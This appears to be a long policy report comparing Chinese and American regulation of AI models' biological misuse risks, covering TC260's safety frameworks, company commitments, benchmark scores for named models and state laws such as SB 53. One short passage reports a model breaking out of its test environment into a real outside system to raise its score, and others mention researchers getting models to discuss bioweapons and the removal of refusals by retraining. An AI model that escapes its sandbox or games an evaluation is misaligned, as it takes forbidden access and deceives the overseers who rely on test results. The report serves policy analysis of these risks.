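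TC260 also recommended that the authorities register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, as well as those used in specific industries. Under that proposal, a capable model used only for in-house drug research might have needed registration. Registration still depends on a service's potential to influence public opinion, and officials do not appear to have adopted a capability threshold.

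### Version 2.0: losing control of knowledge

Version 2.0 describes the risk as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge spreads beyond the people and institutions that now guard it, although the term often refers to an AI system that escapes human direction.

The drafters also explained how this could happen. Developers train models on very broad collections of data, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons, China Daily reported when version 2.0 came out. According to Sheehan and Singer, the drafters added that extremists and terrorists may be able to acquire such knowledge through "retrieval-augmented generation", in which software searches a database or the web for relevant documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. This lets a model give information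 that was not in its training data.

The framework's main countermeasure looks inadequate for models that can search the web. Version 2.0 repeats, in almost the same words, version 1.0's advice to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. Excluding a paper from the training data does little good if the model can find it online and explain it. A developer would also have to control which sources the model can search, or check its answers before the user sees them.

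The advice also does not help with a model that has already learned the material. Researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua University tested a method for erasing hazardous knowledge from a trained model and found that it worked better than the alternatives they tried, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

Version 2.0 covers open-source models, which Chinese developers had been releasing in large numbers, in much more detail. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. One concern in the framework is that a defect in a base model will spread to every product built on it. Another is that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models" of their own. The framework recommends strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread from base models, a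 response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

Searching a model for inherited flaws does little to prevent biological misuse, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can download a model that has no such flaws and retrain it until it no longer refuses.

Version 2.0 also calls for more general measures, such as an AI safety assessment system, which could eventually include biological tests, and "circuit breakers" to stop a system in an extreme situation. Circuit breakers are meant for AI systems that are out of control, and would help with biological misuse only if somebody noticed the misuse in time and the model was still running on the company's servers.

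### Grading a model that can help with pathogens

Version 1.0 only proposed that the authorities grade AI systems. Version 2.0 names five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists three criteria for choosing among them: application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use.

Take the Beijing company's study aid for biology students again. Suppose that its model now outperforms virologists at laboratory troubleshooting, and that three million people use it. The criteria leave room for two quite different grades:

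| Criterion | If the grader considers only the intended use | If the grader also considers foreseeable misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Education, fairly harmless | Education, but also possible help with a weapon |
| Level of intelligence | High | High, including in a dangerous field |
| Scale of use | Large | Large, and more likely to include a malicious user |
| Plausible grade | Moderate or considerable | Major or extremely serious |

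These grades depend on judgement rather than a formula. The Framework sets out principles for grading, and TC260 left the detailed method to a separate national standard. Sheehan and Singer describe the system as relatively high-level and report that the drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it. An education regulator assessing a study aid, for example, would naturally consider cheating and children's welfare before pathogens.

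The scale criterion is also awkward for biological weapons, because the number of users affects how likely an attack is but is a poor guide to how bad it would be. Suppose the same model has only 40 users, all in one vaccine laboratory. Its small scale would lower the grade, which would usually be reasonable, because 40 known employees are less likely to include an attacker than three million strangers. But if one of the 40 did want to cause an outbreak, that person would have the equipment and training to use the model's advice.

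The grade has no legal consequences. A company that rated its own study aid "extremely serious" would still have to complete the ordinary registration before releasing it to the public, but the rating would not block the release or require a biological test.

### Version 3.0: agents, cyberattacks and catastrophic risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) responds mainly to AI agents. Its preface describes AI as moving from answering questions to performing tasks, and raises the concern that models may improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. New sections cover agents, robots and the effect of AI on cybersecurity, and an appendix sets out a framework for managing the risks of agents. A box on unexpected behaviour mentions a model that broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system to improve its score. This description matches the break-in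 at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July.

Two changes matter for biological misuse, though neither is specific to it. The opening principles call for research into shared norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" from AI, and for timely action against risks to human survival. The section on models also describes the problem with open-source safeguards more accurately than version 2.0 did, noting that users may remove, weaken or bypass them and that the developer cannot repair every copy afterwards. TC260 criticises closed models as well, because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders struggle to check them.

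It is less clear what happened to the passage on weapons knowledge. The official announcement says that TC260 updated the list of risks and adjusted the countermeasures, but it does not mention biology. Neither do the experts interviewed by China Daily and in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on 央广网, the website of China's national radio. These sources summarise a long document, so the omission does not show that TC260 removed the passage. Four days before the release, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter ran a brief headed "China’s AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", so the CAC was paying attention to the subject.

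The new material on agents could help indirectly. TC260 lists excessive permissions among the risks of agents, and a company that limited which programs an agent can use could keep it away from biological design tools. However, TC260 is mostly concerned with agents that exceed or misunderstand their instructions, or that outsiders hijack, rather than agents that follow a user's instructions to help design something dangerous.

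Version 3.0 keeps the three grading criteria and, according to the radio article, puts more emphasis on matching safety measures to the level of risk. In the same article, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, concedes that there is still no regular professional testing of safety guardrails. If the authorities introduce such testing, it could cover pathogens.

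### How a recommendation can become a rule

A passage in the Framework can gain force in stages. TC260 first turns it into a standard with requirements that a company can check. Even if that standard is only recommended, it can then affect companies through registration, as the refusal tests in GB/T 45654-2025 do. The CAC can also put the idea directly into a binding measure.

Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but expect China to turn its text into binding rules much faster. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0. The newsletter issue Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* noted that such plans had begun to cover frontier risks, meaning dangers from the most advanced models. The later history of four recommendations gives a mixed picture:

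| Recommendation | First appeared in | What followed by December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated content | Version 1.0 | GB 45438-2025, in force since September 1, 2025 | Yes |
| Grade AI by level of risk | Version 1.0; five levels in 2.0 | Draft national standard of July 15, 2026 | No |
| Register systems above a capability threshold | Version 1.0 | No rule apparent | No |
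| Keep weapons data out of training | Version 1.0; repeated in 2.0 | No rule apparent | No |

Labelling is the clearest success. Version 1.0 called for standards and regulations on visible and hidden labels, and a mandatory standard took effect less than a year later. But the Framework may have contributed little to this, because the CAC published draft labelling rules within days of version 1.0 and was evidently already working on them.

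The link is easier to follow for risk grading. Ten days after the release of version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on the subject, and published the draft the following July. That draft grades applications rather than models, so it may have the same difficulty with the study aid as the Framework.

The advice on weapons data has been public since September 2024 but does not appear to have entered any standard or regulation. TC260 had two early opportunities to include it. In April 2025 the authorities issued the first national standards on AI security, which addressed only current harms and not emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. On September 22, 2025, a week after version 2.0 described the spread of weapons knowledge, TC260 released a practice guide on responding to AI emergencies.

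That guide covers harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. It sorts incidents into four levels of severity, the highest of which includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Concordia AI found a few brief references to AI-assisted cyberattacks but none to other dangerous kinds of misuse. If a chatbot helped someone produce a pathogen, the company could perhaps report this under harmful content, but the guide would not have prepared the company's staff for such an incident.

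### What the Framework shows about official priorities

Some observers see the Framework as evidence that Chinese officials are worried about catastrophic risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found "substantial treatment" of frontier risks in version 1.0, and version 2.0 went further. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 brought existential risks, including the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, into policy considerations. He considered this one of its most important updates.

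Other official and semi-official work also addresses dangerous misuse. In February 2026, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology added "misuse in dangerous domains" to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Legal scholars and industry figures who advise on AI policy, including Alibaba and DeepSeek employees, wrote in *Science* that misuse of open-source models could bring "extreme risks" and called for more caution with frontier models.

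Version 2.0 of the Framework seems to have been written mainly for a domestic audience, although its passages on catastrophe could also serve diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer reached this conclusion after considering the diplomatic explanation. The authorities released version 2.0 at China's own cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations the week after, and TC260 had already begun turning version 1.0 into Chinese standards. The evidence for a diplomatic purpose is that TC260 publishes the Framework in English as well as Chinese, and wrote version 1.0 partly to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Concordia AI presented version 3.0 as a clue to China's thinking before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

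A stronger objection is that Chinese regulators have acted mainly on concerns other than biological misuse. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the priority in binding rules, even though version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks. The tests companies face before registration support this view, since they must include at least 50 safety questions on subversion but don't have to include any specifically on pathogens. TC260 also calls innovation the "first priority" in the opening principles of version 3.0.

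Official concern about catastrophe is also uneven. China's arms control white paper highlighted AI and dual-use chemicals but did not address other ways AI could contribute to CBRN weapons, according to AI Safety in China. The same issue reports that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control over very advanced AI medium-to-low governance priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

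The two readings are compatible, because officials can worry about a danger without regulating it. The Framework is good evidence that officials and their advisers take biological misuse seriously enough to write about it repeatedly, but weak evidence that they will make companies do anything about it. Regulators have gone more than two years without a rule on weapons data, which suggests that they don't consider the subject urgent. But the delay may have a more practical cause, because rules on training data are hard to enforce, and it would be even harder to tell whether leaving out certain biology papers had made a model safer.

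The final grading standard should be better evidence of how much the concern matters in practice. If TC260 counts help with biological weapons as a reason for a high grade, registration officials will have grounds to ask companies how they tested for it.

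## Company commitments and expert testing in China

Chinese developers have signed several sets of safety commitments that go beyond the law, but these barely mention biology. Chinese research institutes have begun to test models for biological risk, and some of the tests include scores, thresholds and the names of the models.

### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 companies signed six commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), also called the China AI Industry Alliance. The alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai), ByteDance's cloud company and DeepSeek, which appears as "DeepQuest" in the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence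 Safety Commitments* (2024).

The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, inform the public about their models' abilities and limits, and carry out safety research. Under the second commitment, red-teaming experts test each model before its release or update. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. None of the six commitments mentions biology, weapons or CBRN. Under the first, companies promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", so a company could set a limit for biological uplift or leave biology out.

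The alliance and CAICT released an updated version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the sixth commitment now includes assessing the "abuse of AI systems in high-risk scenarios", without defining those scenarios. At the same session, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for CBRN weapons, so the organisers evidently knew of this risk, but they did not name it in the commitment.

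Five more companies had joined by then, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, for a total of 22. Moonshot AI was not among them. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI.

Nobody audits compliance with the 2024 commitments, and there is no penalty for breaking them. CAICT has collected 43 examples of how companies carry them out, but Concordia AI found the published summaries too generic to reveal much about any one company. A signatory that released a model without red-teaming it would break its promise, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the company does not have to publish red-teaming results.

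### Chinese signatures to the Seoul commitments

The first companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, came from several countries, including China, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Zhipu was the Chinese company among them, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds. The commitments let each company choose which risks to cover and do not name biological weapons, although the leading American developers chose to include them.

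In 2025, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve developers with published policies of this kind in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None was Chinese. The three Chinese signatories do not appear to have published one since, so they seem to have missed the deadline by almost two years. Mistral, IBM and Samsung had also signed and were missing from the list.

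### Yellow and red lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the most detailed Chinese proposal for what such a framework should contain. Researchers at Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released it in July 2025 as a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose models.

An assessment under the framework considers where people will use a model, who might misuse it, and which of its abilities would help them. A red line marks an outcome that the two organisations consider intolerable, and a yellow line gives early warning of one. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone, and the developer can release it routinely if it keeps monitoring the model. If a model crosses a yellow line, the developer should strengthen safeguards and use a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both until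 it has reduced the risk.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this scheme to 18 models and proposes two yellow lines for biology. Both use a "safety score" from 0 to 100, and a model crosses a line when its score is too low.

One line concerns laboratory troubleshooting, and a model crosses it when its average error rate on two tests is lower than the human experts' average of 41.3%. In BioLP-Bench, the model has to find a mistake planted in a laboratory protocol. Experts succeed 38.4% of the time, an error rate of 61.6%. In ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, the model answers multiple-choice questions about fixing a protocol. Experts score 79%, an error rate of 21%.

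The other line combines dangerous knowledge with willingness to share it. The laboratory averaged four numbers:

- the experts' error rate on WMDP-Biology, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology (39.5%);
- an assumed expert error rate in predicting whether proteins are toxic (20%);
- a minimum refusal rate for openly harmful questions (80%);
- a minimum refusal rate for SOSBench, a set of 600 more elaborate harmful requests (80%).

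The average is 54.9, which the laboratory rounds to 55. DeepSeek-R1, for example, made errors on 13.7% of the WMDP questions and 11.6% of the toxicity questions. It refused 84.5% of the openly harmful questions and 50.4% of the elaborate requests:

(13.7 + 11.6 + 84.5 + 50.4) ÷ 4 = 40.1

R1 had therefore crossed the line by about 15 points.

### How the models scored

The table shows some of the published results, with the two safety scores calculated from the laboratory's formulas. Qwen is Alibaba's family of models.

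| Model | BioLP-Bench: correct | ProtocolQA: correct | WMDP-Biology: correct | SOSBench: refused | Troubleshooting score (line: 41.3) | Knowledge score (line: 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.4% | 48.1% | 84.4% | 12.8% | 70 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 76.9% | 86.3% | 50.4% | 51 | 40 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 18.2% | 39.8% | 81.3% | 33.2% | 71 | 32 |
| Qwen-3-32B, with reasoning | 18.9% | 63.0% | 83.4% | 19.0% | 59 | 21 |
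| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.0% | 69.4% | 85.2% | 64.6% | 47 | 34 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.8% | 87.7% | 74.8% | 45 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 44.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% | 87.7% | 46 | 57 |

No model crossed the troubleshooting line, though o4-mini came within four points. It beat the experts at finding planted errors but did worse than they did on ProtocolQA, so its average score doesn't show its lead on the first task. The laboratory also tested the models without tools and made little effort to draw out their best performance. It suspected that some might already have crossed the line with more effort.

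Sixteen of the 18 models had crossed the knowledge line, including all eight Chinese ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and a small Llama model from Meta had not. Because nearly every model crosses the line, it is little help in identifying the dangerous ones. The expert baseline for WMDP comes from two people working without reference materials, and even a small Qwen model beat it comfortably.

Under the formula, a model that answered every knowledge question correctly and refused every harmful request would still be in the yellow zone, with a score of (0 + 0 + 100 + 100) ÷ 4 = 50. That is reasonable for an open-weight model, whose users can remove its refusals. It makes less sense for a model that the company runs on its own servers behind strong safeguards, because no improvement in those safeguards could bring it back to green.

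The laboratory called its lines preliminary and asked for more detailed study of the threats. Overall, it concluded that it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It used automated tests in place of trials with people, so the scores do not measure uplift.

DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed similar knowledge on the WMDP questions (84.4% and 87.1%), but on SOSBench, DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8% of the requests and Claude, with its reasoning switched on, refused 95.6%. A developer can evidently train a knowledgeable model to refuse much more often than DeepSeek-V3 did.

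These rates go out of date quickly, however. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio, an American organisation, therefore regularly repeats its test of 542 biology prompts. It also measures how often models answer harmless questions. The two refusal tests in Shanghai contained only harmful requests, so they did not measure this.

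### What follows when a model crosses a line

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested other organisations' models and cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek act on the results. The recommended response also came too late for the eight Chinese models in the study, because all were open-weight and already available to download.

The framework may have more influence through the people who wrote it. In March 2026 TC260 created a working group on AI safety and made the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, its chair. According to Concordia AI, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the first meeting. But the priorities TC260 published a few days later were risk grading, companies' security capability, human-like services, agents, guardrails and data protection. A standard on guardrails could cover biology, though nothing in the list requires it to.

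In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for cybersecurity reasons, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. No Chinese developer appears to have announced a similar delay because of biological risks.

### The evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned

The best recent evidence on a Chinese model comes from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on November 26, 2026. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. The evaluators tested the model through its API, both with and without additional guardrails.

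The model did better than human baselines on selected biology benchmarks. The evaluators did not claim uplift, but they concluded that the model may lower knowledge barriers for some tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as troubleshooting laboratory work and interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best proprietary and open-weight models in all five areas tested, including biology. The other open-weight models in the comparison, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, are also Chinese, so another Chinese model seems to have had stronger dangerous capabilities than DeepSeek's. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot appears to have commissioned a comparable public report.

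Concordia AI stresses that a less capable model is not always less risky in use. Guardrails made the model much more robust, most of all in biology, but downloaded copies have guardrails only if whoever runs them adds them.

Concordia AI also runs a public monitoring platform. When it launched in 2025, it tracked 15 developers worldwide for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". These headline results cover several kinds of risk, so they don't show how much of the rise came from biology.

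### The China AI Safety and Development Association

A foreign government looking for China's equivalent of CAISI will probably find the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) first. This coalition of leading Chinese institutions introduced itself at the AI summit in France in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In July 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission said publicly that CnAISDA's members had founded it "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had confirmed the government's support.

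So far the association's visible work has been to bring people together and speak for Chinese experts abroad. It organised the conference session where the updated company commitments came out, and it backs CAICT's efforts to promote them. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) credits it with bringing together leading experts but sees obstacles to turning its ambition into influence. The association does not appear to have its own testing programme or agreements giving it access to unreleased models.

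Some of the association's limits come from being a coalition rather than a government office like CAISI. It can draw on its members' skills, but each member keeps its own staff, budget and priorities, and none needs the association's permission to test a model.

### Does the Chinese state test for biology?

CAICT is closer to a state tester. It launched its safety benchmark in 2024 and added misuse in dangerous domains and several other subjects in February 2026. Companies take part through the industry alliance. In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

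CAICT's published results have not kept up with its plans. During 2025 they covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, and the first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new subjects, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would examine the rest. CAICT also usually leaves out the names of the models, so readers can learn that a serious weakness exists in the industry but not which product has it.

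In July 2026 Chinese authorities began building another safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations among the problems the benchmark addresses, which suggests that biology is not the main concern.

The CAC tests chatbots for banned content before they open to the public. However, no Chinese state body appears to test general-purpose models for biological capability before release, as CAISI does under its agreements with American developers. Chinese agencies could be doing so in secret, and the military or the security services would have reasons to. CAISI's arrangement, by contrast, is publicly known.

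### How much developers disclose

No leading Chinese developer appears to publish biological test results routinely when it releases a model. DeepSeek comes closest, but its evaluator published the results. If the number in the model's name is a date, they came out more than three months after that version. No reliable industry-wide count seems to exist, and a company may include a few safety scores in a technical paper without mentioning biology.

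The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risks, gave DeepSeek a failing grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and the institute called inadequate safety a global problem and "not a regional one".

The grades partly measure how much companies publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, along with a survey that DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer. A company that tested thoroughly but published little could therefore get a poor grade, which would be unfair to its engineers, although the public has no other way to judge them.

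Some Chinese companies probably test more than they publish. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 over its cyber abilities, so it almost certainly assessed them first, and DeepSeek's decision to pay for an outside evaluation suggests that it takes the subject seriously. Neither example shows that a company tested for biological uplift before releasing a model. Concordia AI has found growing attention to chemical and biological misuse in Chinese research on evaluations, so a developer that wanted to run such tests could find experts in China.

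A shortage of computing power may be another reason for testing less. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry building around such constraints, and a company short of chips may prefer to use them for training and serving customers. This is a better reason to skip elaborate tests of agents than to skip a few thousand multiple-choice questions, which take very little computing power compared with training a large model.

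Developers, like CAISI, can also argue that publishing detailed results would help attackers, but that is a weak reason to withhold everything. Shanghai AI Laboratory published overall scores for named DeepSeek and Alibaba models, and DeepSeek has now let Concordia AI publish its findings.

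## How the rules apply to three kinds of model

The rules for a dangerous answer about biology depend on who trained the model, where it runs and who can use it. The three hypothetical models below all outperform virologists at laboratory troubleshooting and could each give a novice real help with a pathogen.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | California company with $5 billion in revenue | Beijing company with $200 million in revenue | California company with $5 billion in revenue |
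| Training run | 1.2 × 10^26 operations | 7.2 × 10^24 operations | 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
| Who can use it | Customers online, outside mainland China | Anyone who downloads it, and the mainland public through a chatbot | The developer's own staff |

The open-weight model uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 7.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 7% of the threshold in the state laws. Only California's law is in effect in December 2026, because New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027.

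### A closed American model

Federal law places no biology requirements on the company while it trains its closed model. The 2023 order would have required it to report the training run, but that duty ended in January 2025. Under SB 53, the company counts as a frontier developer as soon as training starts, and its revenue is high enough that it must have a published framework for catastrophic risk. The framework does not have to include a commitment to test the model during training. CAISI may ask to examine an early version of the model, but the company may decline. Chinese law does not affect the training as long as the company keeps the service out of mainland China.

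California requires a company to report a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but no California law sets a standard that the model must meet before release, as Moses notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). New York nearly had such a standard. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of the RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which included harm from biological weapons. The March 2026 amendments removed that ban.

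Illinois will go further than either state in checking compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a requirement that large developers undergo an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law, which is different from testing the model on virology.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an example of a closed release. SecureBio tested two unreleased versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, while OpenAI had switched off the API filter that blocks biological content. On SecureBio's fixed question sets, the model outscored all the human experts. It also did well on agentic tasks, though those results were less conclusive. SB 53 requires OpenAI to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it did not require the company to let SecureBio or anyone else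 test the model on biology. Anthropic likewise decided for itself how to test Mythos 5.2 with teams of experts.

Suppose that, months after release, staff at the invented company find that a customer has used the model to fix a failing experiment with a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has been hurt. The model runs on the company's own servers, so the company can close the account, keep the records and tighten its filters within hours. No federal AI rule requires these steps, and the Super Intelligence Force has only requested immediate disclosure. California requires these steps only if the company's own framework promises them, because an attempt that hurts nobody is not a critical safety incident.

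An outsider could try to report the case instead, because SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But the same narrow definition of an incident applies, and the Office may choose not to review such reports.

### A Chinese open-weight model

The Beijing company needs no registration to train its model. Because it plans to offer a chatbot, the rules on training data apply, and it may need an ethics committee's approval, but none of these rules requires it to leave ordinary virology out of the training data. It can ignore the AI Safety Governance Framework's advice on weapons data. American law imposes no duty at this stage, since the training run is far below California's threshold.

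The company then opens its chatbot to the public and publishes the weights. The chatbot must be registered, but publishing the weights apparently does not require registration. The Interim Measures govern services that generate content for the mainland public, and a file of weights generates nothing until someone runs it. Officials could read the Measures more broadly, and no public decision seems to have settled the question. Even if officials have approved the chatbot, some of what they reviewed, such as the keyword filter, stays on the company's servers when someone downloads the weights.

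California defines release more clearly. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it. The hypothetical model falls outside the law because its training run was too small, whether or not its weights are open.

Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai had reported no results from tests of the model's safeguards. CAISI ran its own tests, including a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered these questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the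 results do not measure uplift. CAISI also tested a downloaded copy of the model on its own servers, and Z.ai's public service might behave differently.

CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and reports that it has doubled every year since 2022. If it kept doubling, it would reach $840 million in 2028, and California would first treat Z.ai as a large developer in 2029. Until then, Z.ai would face no fine under SB 53, even if one of its models exceeded the computing threshold.

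Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 as an online service in mid-July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, which would let other organisations host and modify it, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Outsiders therefore had a short period to test K3 while they could still influence the release. The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, used that period for a joint evaluation, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on cyber. Neither government appears to have published a biological test of K3 before the planned date.

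If staff at the invented Beijing company find the dangerous conversation on their own chatbot, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the company to act against the user and report the case, even though nobody has been hurt. The company's duties are less clear when a tester, rather than a criminal, exposes the weakness. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, BBC, 2026) reported that a security firm got two Kimi models to discuss biological weapons and that Moonshot was conducting an internal review. A provider that discovers illegal content on its mainland service must correct the model and tell the authorities, but it is not publicly known whether Moonshot made such a report or needed to.

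### After someone modifies the weights

Someone in a third country could download the Beijing company's model, retrain it until it no longer refuses, and run it on rented computers. Article 14 would have no practical effect, because the company could not discover the misuse. No American AI rule covers this user either. Local criminal law probably does, but the police would first have to learn about the case. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall argues that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that developers control.

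If another company hosts the modified model for the public in mainland China, it becomes a provider itself, with its own duties under the Interim Measures. A California start-up that hosted the model for Americans would probably have no duties under SB 53, even if the original model had been much larger.

Suppose the original developer used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the start-up added 10^23 to remove the refusals. The modified model is still a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the start-up has used less than a thousandth of the total. The most natural reading seems to be that the start-up is not a frontier developer, although Cooley advises companies that retrain or materially modify frontier models to check whether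 the New York law covers them.

The first version of New York's law would have covered some smaller models too. It included any model that a developer had made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, if the stronger one was a frontier model. A distilled model can be cheap to train and still contain a lot of virology knowledge. The legislature removed the distillation provision in the same amendments that dropped the ban on unreasonably risky models.

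Two other provisions help the original developer. SB 53 treats an unauthorised modification of a model's weights as an incident if it leads to death or injury, but open-weight licences generally permit modification, so removing the safeguards may be authorised. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer facing penalties may still argue that another person was responsible for the harm.

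Nobody can recall published weights, so a biological test is most useful before release, and it should examine what a hostile user could turn the model into. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test from August 2025. OpenAI retrained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology, using tasks related to creating biological threats and giving it web access. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological capability. OpenAI tested its own product and used its own scale, but this kind of test is still more informative about an open-weight release than a refusal test. CAISI itself describes its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

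Neither country requires a test of this kind. In California, a large developer that promised one in its framework would have to carry it out. Chinese policy on open weights may be less settled than it looks. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent, but no binding restriction on publishing weights appears to have followed.

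### A model that never leaves the company

The third company trains a model as large as the closed one but keeps it for its own drug research. Because the company does not release the model, California does not require a transparency report, and the federal early-access arrangement does not apply either. CAISI could test the model only if the company agreed.

Of the jurisdictions compared here, only California now requires a company to tell officials about catastrophic risks from a model like this. The company's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". But SB 53 doesn't define "extensively", and a company could argue that use by ten biologists in one laboratory isn't extensive. The regular summaries for the Office of Emergency Services cover "any assessment" of these risks, so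 a company whose framework calls for few assessments will have little to send.

A company can also move an internal model more easily than a public service, because the internal model has no customers. If the company trains and runs the model entirely in Texas, New York's law would not apply, since it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. California's law sets no minimum level of activity in the state, according to DLA Piper (2026), but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply beyond the state's borders. A Texas company with no operations or users in California would have a decent argument that California's law does not apply to it. New York also exempts its accredited universities when they are doing academic research on AI models, whatever those models can do.

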